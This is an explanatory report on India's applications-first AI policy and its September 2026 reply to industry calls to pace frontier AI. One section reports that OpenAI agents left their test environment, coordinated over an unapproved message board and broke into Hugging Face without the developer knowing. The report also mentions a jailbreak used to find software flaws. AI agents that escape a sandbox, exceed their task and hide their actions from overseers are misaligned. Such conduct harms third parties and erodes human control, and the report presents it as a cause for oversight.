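# India's applications-first answer to the calls to slow frontier AI (September 2026)

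## What the calls to slow frontier AI asked for, July to September 2026

On 21 September 2026, sources in India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (the IT ministry) said India had no reason to pause its AI work, because it builds applications and models for its own population and does not compete at the frontier. They were responding to the heads of the largest American AI companies, who had agreed nine days earlier that the most advanced AI should improve more slowly. How well the response addresses the calls to slow down depends on what those executives and their employees had asked for, and whom they had asked.

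### Frontier models, automated research, and two ways of slowing down

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can stop being one when better models appear. Few companies build them. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as the four biggest laboratories. An application, such as a translation service or a tool for reading X-rays, may run on a frontier model or on a much smaller and cheaper model.

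Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of improving AI systems, including writing the training code, choosing the experiments and interpreting the results. The worry is that this could create a feedback loop, known in the field as recursive self-improvement. *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) describes the loop as AI taking over meaningful parts of designing and training its own successors, after which each generation may build the next one faster than people could. Suppose human researchers need twelve months per generation, so that four generations take four years. If each generation instead halves the time needed for the next, the four take twelve, six, three and one and a half months, or less than two years in total. Most of the change then comes at the end, when overseers have the least time to examine it.

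A pause is a halt to the development of more capable frontier models, for a set time or until certain conditions hold. Pacing means deliberately slowing improvement in frontier models without stopping it. The people who called for restraint in 2026 mostly wanted pacing. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin attributed this to a certain fatalism in the industry. On this view, someone will eventually build whatever can be built, so an indefinite pause is impractical, and the most one can hope for is to slow improvement enough to get safeguards in place first. Neither a pause nor pacing would stop a hospital or a bank from using an existing model.

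### The employees' statement of July

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of two short paragraphs and a single request. They wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. They said nobody can predict well how much this would speed up progress, but it might become too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that governments, industry and society may therefore want more time, but that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together.

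The signatories asked only that the US government back an international effort to build the technical and governmental tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan reported that they did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of slowing later, with a third party to hold all the companies to the same rules.

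The number of signatories grew over the summer. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gave the count on the day of publication. The statement's site showed 1,171 on 29 July and 1,386 on 19 September. The signatories' seniority mattered as much as their number. They included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

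The statement asked for so little that people with different views could sign it, and some signatories added comments that went beyond the common text. Leo Gao of OpenAI called for an actual slowdown, writing that the world must coordinate to slow the race down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government joined in. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, supported the request but warned that it would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

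By Nolan's account, the Trump administration had by then spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models, with few published rules. Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6. The US government could evidently hold back a particular model, but the signatories were asking for a way to slow the whole field at once and to check that everyone was complying.

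### The Hugging Face break-in

The statement followed a security breach that OpenAI had disclosed earlier in July. During an internal test of hacking ability, the company's AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) left their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nolan identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable, unreleased research system.

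The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published on 26 August. It found that the agents had coordinated an attack lasting several days through a shared message board that OpenAI had never approved. Redwood Research, the safety research group where Greenblatt works, reported in its version of the findings that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments, so only a small fraction took part.

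According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. By then, Nolan reported, Hugging Face had found and contained the intrusion itself and gone to the police.

The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and could read more than a thousand complete transcripts of what the agents had written. According to Fortune, OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the public record of what came before and after comes largely from OpenAI's own report. That limit does not affect the central finding that a large group of agents had pursued an aim nobody gave them, against a company unrelated to their task, without the knowledge of the developer running them.

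### Two warnings from inside Anthropic

Until September, the debate over slowing frontier AI took place mainly within the industry. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic for three years, announced on the social network X that he was resigning and leaving the field. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task.

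Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure on it, but not fake. Coxon said that researchers who see the hazards clearly carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. In remarks quoted by White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, he said that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

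Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. (Alignment means making a model's behaviour match human values and intentions.) Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic was doing its best but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The percentage is his own judgement and isn't based on a model or dataset. His remark about the missing plan is harder to dismiss, because he leads that work and had no obvious reason to understate its progress.

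Neither of them proposed a policy. But they described the same trap as the July signatories had, this time in words the public noticed, and members of Congress began to press for action. Martin says the alarm also arose because Anthropic had just reported that users in unnamed countries had tried to use its model Claude for research that could help build biological weapons.

### Amodei's essay of 12 September

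Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, chiefly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would try to do. He argued that the damage had been slight only because the agents were not more capable. He worried, without offering a calculation, that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

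Amodei now supported slowing down, which he had thought senseless in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. He argued that researchers could make better use of the time than in 2023. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, and he wrote that studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so he thought an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He specified that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

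The plan had three parts, which he said need not come strictly in order.

The most concrete request was for embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team from an outside body such as METR the same kind of continuing access as its own employees. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Without it, no company could verify that another had slowed down. Anthropic committed to this part immediately, whatever its rivals did, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of the other frontier companies.

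Under what he called democratic coordination, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He noted that some of this is legally difficult for competitors and would need government support. Under global coordination, the United States and other democratic governments would negotiate to extend the effort to authoritarian states as far as possible, paying serious attention to whether compliance could be verified.

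In the passage that Berkowitz quoted, Amodei also wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead authoritarian regimes, above all the Chinese Communist Party. If the lead were nine months, for example, a ten-month delay for added caution would put a Chinese project that had not slowed down in front. Amodei hoped for a year or two, which by his reasoning democracies could manage alone only if their lead were at least that long. Otherwise, China would have to slow down too, or the lead would have to grow. This is presumably why Anthropic paired the essay with a demand about chips. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called the same day for the US government to block sales of the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China. According to the same report,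 she also called for a national law requiring tests of frontier models, with power to stop unsafe ones.

The ceiling drew an objection the next day. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but asked what kind of lead mattered. One country may have the best model on a benchmark while another uses AI in more factories, schools and hospitals, and Bauschard objected that Amodei had not shown how a small benchmark advantage becomes military domination. Bauschard also found a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which treats AI as something that might escape its makers' control in America but as an obedient instrument of the state in China. This second charge is a little unfair, because Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would run the same alignment risks and would threaten democracies militarily if they avoided them. The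 first objection points to a real gap, because a limit that depends on the size of a lead is of little use until somebody says how to measure the lead.

### How the other companies responded

Amodei published at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a Saturday, and by Berkowitz's timeline the heads of the other three laboratories had backed him within nine hours. Musk was the first, writing "Dario is right" at about 11 a.m. He had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, and Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote at 12.30 p.m. that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but "the details need working through".

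These posts were only a sentence or two long, and some committed their writers to more than others. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, making it the second company to give a definite commitment. He took pacing to mean that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) take time and money. Days earlier, OpenAI had published a policy text supporting international methods for deciding when development should slow or even stop (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Earlier in the year, Hassabis had proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Musk preferred that competitors test one another's models for a week or two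 before release. Nobody named a rate of progress that would count as slow enough.

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and the idea of embedded evaluators, but objected to a small group of laboratories running the effort. He wrote that control had to include other countries and other fields, such as academia. White also quotes him as saying that companies also need to spread AI's benefits faster across countries and communities. His reply comes closer than any other from the industry to the concerns of a country that mainly uses AI.

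Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips involved, rejected the calls to slow down. Zuckerberg argued that every laboratory already has the incentive, the legal liability and the ability to train its models safely at its own pace. Huang said that market forces were enough and that no new laws were necessary. Their position assumes that a company can slow down alone, which the July signatories, including Meta's chief scientist, denied. Martin compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would accept restraint if it were sure the other would too, but neither will go first. Anthropic and OpenAI were also both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, which created strong pressure to move quickly.

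Others doubted the motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, the episode was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. That test is fair for the embedded evaluators, which a company can adopt alone, but less fair for the slowdown, since the argument all along had been that one or two companies cannot slow down without losing ground to the rest.

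### Sanders's ban, and who had to act

Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing, in Berkowitz's summary, to force a pause and to make the most advanced AI illegal. This went further than Amodei's proposal, which would let frontier models keep improving under inspection, at a rate that companies and governments agree on. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible. Coxon and Hubinger had given reason to doubt that it is possible, and someone who shares their doubt will find a ban less extreme than it sounds.

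The July signatories made their request to the US government. Coxon accused two companies. Amodei asked frontier companies to admit evaluators and agree on limits, and asked governments to make that possible. Heck made demands of Washington, and Sanders sought to change American law. None of them asked a country without a frontier developer to stop building applications or training modest models for its own languages and services. The IT ministry's sources were replying to the word "pause", which describes Sanders's demand but not Amodei's.

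The calls did include a role for countries without frontier AI companies. Amodei assigned negotiations with authoritarian states to "the US and other democratic governments", which includes India whether or not it has a frontier company. In November he restated the second part of his plan, saying that democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, took up the July statement in its own recommendations and was more specific. It proposed that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research and on technical means of verifying what others are doing.

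## How India came to put applications before frontier models, 2024 to July 2026

In September 2026, IT ministry sources said that India builds applications and models for its own population. The government had run a programme to do this since March 2024. The finance ministry defended the approach in January 2026, and the IT minister did so in February. In June, a US export order cut Indian users off from two of the most capable models overnight, and officials had to ask how far a country can rely on models that other people own.

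### The IndiaAI Mission

The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024, with a five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about ₹104 billion, or roughly $1.25 billion at the exchange rate of the time). *Transforming India with AI* (2025), an official explainer from the Press Information Bureau, divides the mission into seven parts.

One part of the mission provides shared computing power. Another pays for applications in fields such as health, farming and climate, and had approved thirty of them by July 2025. A platform called AIKosh offers more than 3,000 datasets and 243 ready-made models. The mission received over 500 proposals for foundation models (large models trained on broad data, on which developers can build many applications) and chose four startups in the first phase: Sarvam AI, Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI. The remaining parts cover fellowships and training laboratories,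 finance for startups, and safety research. The first round of safety research supported eight projects on topics such as reducing bias and auditing models.

India's plan included domestic models from the beginning. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Cabinet Approves Over Rs 10,300 Crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a new innovation centre would develop "indigenous" large multimodal models (which handle images and sound as well as text) and models for particular fields. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior IT minister, said the money would make India a force shaping the future of AI for itself and the world. The stated aims included global leadership and self-reliance, but the Cabinet set no goal of matching the best models elsewhere. Its only numerical target for computing was 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips most used for AI).

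India's applications-first policy has always covered more than applications. It puts public money and effort into using AI, and into models suited to domestic needs, ahead of competing at the frontier.

### How a startup gets subsidised computing

Private companies supply the chips, and the government pays part of the user's bill. In August 2024 IndiaAI, the division of the IT ministry that runs the mission, invited companies to offer computing services. NeGD (2025), the ministry's e-governance division, reported that 19 companies bid, 13 presented their offers to a technical committee, and ten qualified to have their prices opened on 22 January 2025. The lowest bid for each type of chip then set the rate. According to a government answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, the companies offered 14,517 GPUs at these rates, which averaged ₹115 per GPU-hour (one hour's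 use of one chip). The government would pay 40 per cent of the cost for eligible users.

To use the scheme, a startup must have official recognition as a startup, experience in AI, and either annual revenue of ₹5 million or funding of ₹10 million, according to IndiaAI's eligibility page. To be recognised, a company must be no more than ten years old and must never have had an annual turnover above ₹1 billion. After an official has checked its papers, the startup submits a project proposal with the technical approach, the expected impact and an estimate of the computing it needs. Requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours are approved automatically. Larger ones go to a committee, which takes applications until the 25th of each month and publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next. The startup then has 30 days to begin, and pays the provider whatever the subsidy does not cover.

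A company adapting an existing model to answer farmers' questions in Marathi might need eight GPUs running day and night for 20 days, or 3,840 GPU-hours. A request of that size would not need committee review. At the average rate it would cost ₹441,600, with the government paying ₹176,640 and the company ₹264,960, or around $3,000. By October 2025 the government was advertising a subsidised rate of ₹65 an hour, which would reduce the company's share to about ₹250,000. Training a new model on 64 GPUs for a month would take 46,080 GPU-hours and need the committee's approval.

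The scheme lowers a real barrier, but its revenue and funding test excludes engineers with an idea but no investor, who would presumably gain most from cheap computing. The scheme also subsidises model-makers more generously than application-makers. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reported that startups building foundation models could have their whole computing cost covered, while the subsidy for applications and the everyday running of models stayed at 40 per cent. Sarvam had by then secured the largest allocation, 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore towards a project costing ₹246.71 crore. The scheme's subsidies totalled about ₹111.85 crore at the time. If that total includes Sarvam's award, one model-maker received nearly nine-tenths of the money.

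### The finance ministry's case against chasing the frontier

The finance ministry's economists gave the fullest defence of the policy in January 2026, in *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the Economic Survey, the ministry's yearly report on the economy. They contrasted two ways of developing AI. In the approach they called top-down and associated with the West, a few very large firms spend enormous sums on frontier models. In the bottom-up approach, many firms, universities and public agencies build small models for particular uses, and the state coordinates their work. They thought India's circumstances made the bottom-up approach "strategically necessary".

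Their first reason was cost. Advanced models take so much capital, computing power and energy that only a few firms can train them, and the economists wrote that closing the gap would mean "prohibitive fiscal costs". They also doubted that the leaders' spending was sound, citing projections that some firms would burn half a trillion in cash by 2030 and warning that the borrowing behind new data centres could spread financial trouble. The conclusion depends only on the point about cost, because even if the spending pays off, India could not have matched it with a programme of ₹104 billion, though it would then have lost more by staying out.

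Every large data centre in India would also compete with households and factories for electricity and water. By the chapter's figures, an AI data centre can use up to 2 million litres of water a day, and India's groundwater is already under strain. Sudden changes in demand can also destabilise a power grid. The economists cited an incident in Northern Virginia in July 2024, when data centres drawing 1,500 megawatts dropped off the grid at once and operators narrowly avoided a blackout.

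The rest of the government did not treat the matter as settled. Shortly before the February summit, S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, told The Hindu in *Major opportunities for AI in jobs and governance* that India often generates renewable power when there is no demand for it, and that data centres could use the surplus. Ministers were meanwhile inviting foreign companies to store and process the world's data in India.

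Electricity matters less in the economists' own simulation than in their argument. They modelled data-centre operators over 40 quarters, letting finance, grid connections and the supply of chips affect one another. In the baseline, demand grew by 24 per cent a year and India accounted for 4 per cent of world demand for GPUs. Finance held operators back at first, but a shortage of chips soon became the main obstacle and lasted for most of the ten years, while the grid mattered only occasionally. When foreign demand grew almost twice as fast, chips became more expensive and the shortage of finance lasted longer. When the economists made credit plentiful and raised domestic demand growth to 32 per cent, operators ran into the chip shortage sooner.

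The paper rightly presents the exercise as a stress test rather than a forecast, because the main result depends a good deal on the assumptions. The model allocates chips partly at random and sets minimum delivery times, so more money alone could never clear the queue. It still illustrates the sensible point that a government can subsidise data centres and be unable to fill them with chips.

According to the chapter, more than a billion Indians have some form of broadband, which makes the country attractive to anyone selling AI services, and India is among the largest contributors to AI research. But private companies do little foundational research there, and money for large training runs is scarce, with few investors willing to fund years of losses before a model earns anything.

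Rules on auditing and transparency impose fixed costs that a rich American laboratory can afford more easily than a small Indian firm. The economists therefore wanted the government to build coordination first, then capacity, and to bring in binding obligations last. Yet they also listed the state's ability to coordinate scattered efforts as one of India's strengths, and proposed a shared public platform for AI modelled on Aadhaar, the national identity system, and UPI, the payments network. Their examples of AI already in use include a network of farming services that had reached 1.8 million farmers in 12 states and a school project that covered 18 classrooms in three schools. These examples show that people want such tools, but give little evidence of whether the state can spread them across a country of India's size.

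The last reason was dependence on other countries. Foreign controls on advanced chips make it risky for India to stake its policy on training frontier models, but relying on foreign companies for finished AI also leaves it exposed to geopolitical changes. The economists expected governments to use AI as a bargaining tool, as they already use minerals and semiconductors. Writing less than five months before the American order, they called complete self-sufficiency "neither feasible nor efficient" and concluded that "passive consumption is the riskiest position of all".

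Together, these reasons make a good case that India should not spend its limited public money on a race with American and Chinese laboratories. The chapter has much less evidence on whether small models are good enough for what India needs. The economists pointed out that small models are cheaper to run, easier to adapt and able to work on a phone or an ordinary computer, citing a single paper, *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* by Peter Belcak and colleagues. They also noted that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been catching up with closed ones. They did not entirely rule out larger efforts, since attempts to build frontier models would yield know-how that smaller projects could use.

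In the same chapter, the finance ministry's economists also proposed controlling the pace of AI adoption, which the IT ministry's sources left out in September. An AI Economic Council would decide which uses to deploy now, pilot or defer, depending on whether skills, laws and the labour market were ready, because replacing workers too quickly could destabilise a country with so much labour. The economists also recommended that India's safety institute work with its British or American counterparts on joint tests of high-risk models. The Economic Survey thus gives India an interest in frontier safety even though it advises against building frontier models.

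### Vaishnaw's five layers and the 90 per cent

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first of the international AI summits to be held in the Global South. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, presented the policy to a foreign audience there. He divided AI into five layers (applications, models, computing power, data centres and energy) and said India was working on all of them.

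He put applications first because he expected them to bring the financial return and most of the benefit to ordinary people. He connected sovereignty with the model layer, where India wanted models in many languages that it could control. He called computing power a public good and said the shared pool stood at 38,000 GPUs, with 20,000 more to follow. On energy, he pointed out that more than half of India's generating capacity was already clean. He expected investment across the five layers to exceed $200 billion within two years. That was a far larger commitment to physical infrastructure than the finance ministry's economists had recommended a month before, although most of the money was to come from private companies.

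Vaishnaw accepted that very large models would keep pushing the frontier, but said smaller, focused models could handle more than 90 per cent of uses at much lower cost. The figure is best read as a minister's estimate. In the published version of his remarks, he cites no study, survey or test to support it and does not specify what counts as a use or how small the models would be.

The estimate may well be true as a count of tasks. Translating a form, transcribing a phone call and reading a meter are common jobs that don't require the best model in the world. But a count gives every task the same weight. Suppose a bank's systems answer 10,000 routine questions in a day and must also stop one skilled intruder. A small model that answers all the questions covers 99.99 per cent of the bank's uses, but the bank may still badly want a frontier model to stop the intruder. The share of tasks that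 need a frontier model also changes over time, as developers find uses for abilities that earlier models lacked.

Krishnan had made a similar case to The Hindu a few days earlier. He said India had to be frugal, and that this was why the approach appealed to poorer countries. Asked about the state of AI research, he said the practical value of agents was uncertain and that smaller language, vision and sector-specific tools offered more immediate benefit. The agentic vision might come to pass, he said, but it was "still far off". Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Crop-advice tools are no less useful because of that, but the preference for small tools rested on a timetable that was wrong, and agents can attack an Indian company whether or not it uses them itself.

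Krishnan held the same position until the week before the American order. On 5 June, according to Outlook Business, he told a software industry gathering that the government's job was to supply computing power, models and data, and that revenue would come once companies had put applications to use in factories, farms, hospitals and schools.

### The June cutoff

Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, already Saturday in India. It ordered the company to suspend access to its newly launched models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans.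 Its other models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards, that could make Fable 5 find software flaws. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration and seen only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a clear and fair process set out in law. The government's evidence is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order was proportionate. Neither side's account suggests that India was the target.

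Politicians and commentators in India mostly described the episode as a ban on foreigners. The order applied only to foreigners, but American businesses lost the models too because, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. That gave the US government a strong reason to settle the matter quickly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note for clients, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need ways of checking nationality. The greater worry for India is that, once companies can do so, a similar order could shut out Indians while Americans carry on working, and the US government would face much less pressure to lift it.

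In the last week of June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations the government had approved. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said his office had worked closely with Anthropic to analyse and approve the model. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the government, particularly about foreign users. Switching to OpenAI would not have solved the problem either, because it had just released GPT-5.6 to only a small set of approved customers at the government's request.

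### How India responded

The first reactions in India were calls for independence. Prokerala's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026) quotes Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament who leads the ruling party's youth wing, as saying on 13 June that "there is simply no alternative to building sovereign AI capability". The next day, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) described proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year alongside calls to make more use of open-source models. The fund would be far more expensive, at about twenty times the roughly $250 million that the IndiaAI Mission spends in an average year. A company can download an open-weight model immediately and keep running it whatever the US government decides.

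The government began a review of its AI strategy. Kumar, in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, relayed an Economic Times report that the government was also planning domestically controlled infrastructure to limit the harm from any future restrictions. It had asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find gaps in the AI strategy and suggest ways to fill them, which could lead to a larger IndiaAI Mission or a new programme. More data centres in India would keep processing within the country. The report relied on one unnamed source and described intentions that, at that stage, had no budget or date.

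Krishnan raised the problem in Washington, where he attended the Pax Silica Summit, a meeting on AI supply chains. The news agency ANI, in *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), quoted him on 25 June as saying that if India was to use American models in its services, "we can't have abrupt cutoffs". He said the Americans had explained their concerns and how they would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue".

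The controls ended five days later, though the reports do not link this to his visit. In describing the assurance, Krishnan mentioned no written agreement, no definition of a trusted partner and no promise of notice before a future order. The June directive had made no exception for friendly countries and covered even foreigners on Anthropic's staff. The assurance may help India get a hearing sooner next time, but a hospital or tax office could not safely rely on it.

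Some in India thought the country's large market already protected it better than building a frontier model would. In *The fable lesson*, Yadav (2026) argued that India should not respond by building one, because it lacks the computing power and has no chip industry to supply it, and the attempt would divert money and attention from its strengths. He preferred to use the Indian market as leverage, since it is the largest for AI users and developers outside the United States and China. He cited a report that 41 per cent of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 26 per cent in China and 19 per cent in the United States.

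The advice against a frontier model agrees with the finance ministry's reasoning. The argument that India's market gives it leverage is less convincing in this case, because that leverage works mainly on companies. Anthropic already wanted to serve its Indian customers and publicly disagreed with the order, but obeyed it within hours. For the leverage to work, the market would have to matter to the American officials who issue such orders, and they were acting on national security grounds.

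### Building on other people's models

On 12 June, hours before the directive reached Anthropic, Krishnan launched Varya, a video-generating model from the startup Avataar.ai that the IndiaAI Mission had supported. He said that India "won't be second to anybody in an effort of this nature", referring to a model of 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) whose selling point is its low price. The company's chief executive said that users could make 211 seconds of video for ₹100. The Pioneer's headline, *India won't be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026), makes Krishnan's remark sound like a promise to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. But Varya is the kind of model that the applications-first policy favours, and his remark is compatible with staying away from the frontier.

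The difficulty is with applications that depend on frontier models. Yadav described India's strategy of the previous three years as building on models made by others and treating them like electricity, which a business uses without asking who generates it. India's large software companies also work this way. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services, the biggest of them, will give Claude to 50,000 of its employees and build products on it for clients in finance, healthcare and the public sector. The June order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so work that used them could continue, but a future order might cover them too.

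Domestically controlled infrastructure protects against only part of this risk. A data centre in India can run Indian and open-weight models, but it cannot run Fable 5 without permission from Anthropic, which itself needed the US government's permission. Its chips are also imported and subject to the same kind of controls. An alternative model that it has already tested and can switch to would help an Indian company most, even if that model is somewhat worse. A small domestic model may be just as good for translation or crop advice, but there was no Indian substitute for the most demanding software and security work in June 2026. A firm that had built a service for such work on Fable 5 had to use a weaker model or wait until July.

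## The IT ministry's answer of 21 September and whether its reasoning holds

Less than three months after Fable 5 returned to Indian users, the government faced the question of whether it agreed with the makers of frontier models that these models were improving too fast. The Press Trust of India (PTI), a national news agency, reported the IT ministry's answer on Monday 21 September in a story that Business Standard published as *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026).

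### What the ministry's sources said

PTI attributed every answer to unnamed "IT Ministry sources" and cited no policy document, so its story records ministry officials' thinking rather than a government decision.

The sources were asked whether India was considering slowing the pace of AI, given the alarm abroad. They replied that India was not at the frontier, "so there is no reason we should pause any of our research", and that the trouble was coming from frontier models. They said India had intended from the beginning to build applications and models that can work for its people, not necessarily frontier models. They said they were concerned about safety but did not think this required India to pause.

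Another question was whether the government would tighten its rules on reporting incidents, now that AI agents had acted beyond their assigned tasks. The sources said such an event already counts as a cyber incident and must be reported. They said the ministry was already tightening the reporting norms, the deadlines and what reports must contain.

The headlines went further than the quoted answers. The sources spoke of pausing research, but Business Standard's headline said they rejected a slower "AI push", and the summary at the top of Rediff's *India Prioritises People-Centric AI Amidst Global Pause Calls* (2026) said the ministry was committed to accelerating. None of the quoted answers contains a promise to accelerate anything. The difference matters because research is a small part of what India does with AI. A good reason to keep training a Marathi speech model does not necessarily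 justify putting AI agents into tax offices as fast as possible.

### Vaishnaw on user safety and nuclear technology

The same PTI story included remarks Vaishnaw had made about AI safety the Thursday before, 17 September. He said regulation always has a role because every new technology brings risks as well as benefits. Regulation is mainly about the safety of users, he said, and he thought this was a very large concern in AI. He said people can imagine how to be safe with nuclear technology much more easily than with AI because nuclear technology is "very physical". He also said the government was working with industry to find the right way to regulate AI.

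Vaishnaw did not elaborate on the comparison, but he presumably meant that AI is harder to contain and monitor than a reactor. A reactor stays in one place, and its operators can count the fuel, put walls around the core and measure any radiation that escapes. A model is a file that people can copy, and its failures may look like normal work until somebody checks.

The comparison suits the use of AI better than the training of frontier models. Training needs many thousands of chips in large buildings with heavy power connections, which an inspector can visit and count. Once a model is running inside thousands of different products, there is much less to inspect. Although Vaishnaw did not draw this conclusion himself, his reasoning implies that applications, where India has chosen to concentrate, should be among the hardest parts of AI to make safe.

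His remarks don't contradict what the sources said four days later, since a government can regulate a technology without pausing research on it. But his remarks do make it harder to treat safety as a problem for other countries.

### The argument step by step

The sources gave their reasons in scattered answers. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. The calls to slow down are about frontier models.
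2. India is not at the frontier.
3. India's aim was always to build applications and models that work for its own people.
4. India therefore has no research that it needs to pause.
5. The safety concerns are real, but India can meet them in other ways, through incident reporting and regulation.

The argument also assumes, though the sources don't say so, that research behind the frontier does not add to the danger that the calls were about. This is easy to accept for most Indian research. The July signatories and Amodei were mainly worried about AI systems that build their own successors, and a low-cost video generator such as Varya does not bring those noticeably closer. If India had stopped every subsidised training run on 21 September, Anthropic and OpenAI would have carried on at the same speed, and Indian users would have waited longer for models in their own languages.

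The ministry's sources gave a sound answer to whether India should pause its own work. They left open whether India should support a slowdown by the countries and companies at the frontier, though PTI's story does not show anyone asking them about other countries. A government can easily decline to pause its own work and still support a slowdown elsewhere. Switzerland, for example, has no coast and no whaling fleet, but it belongs to the International Whaling Commission and votes on how many whales other countries may catch.

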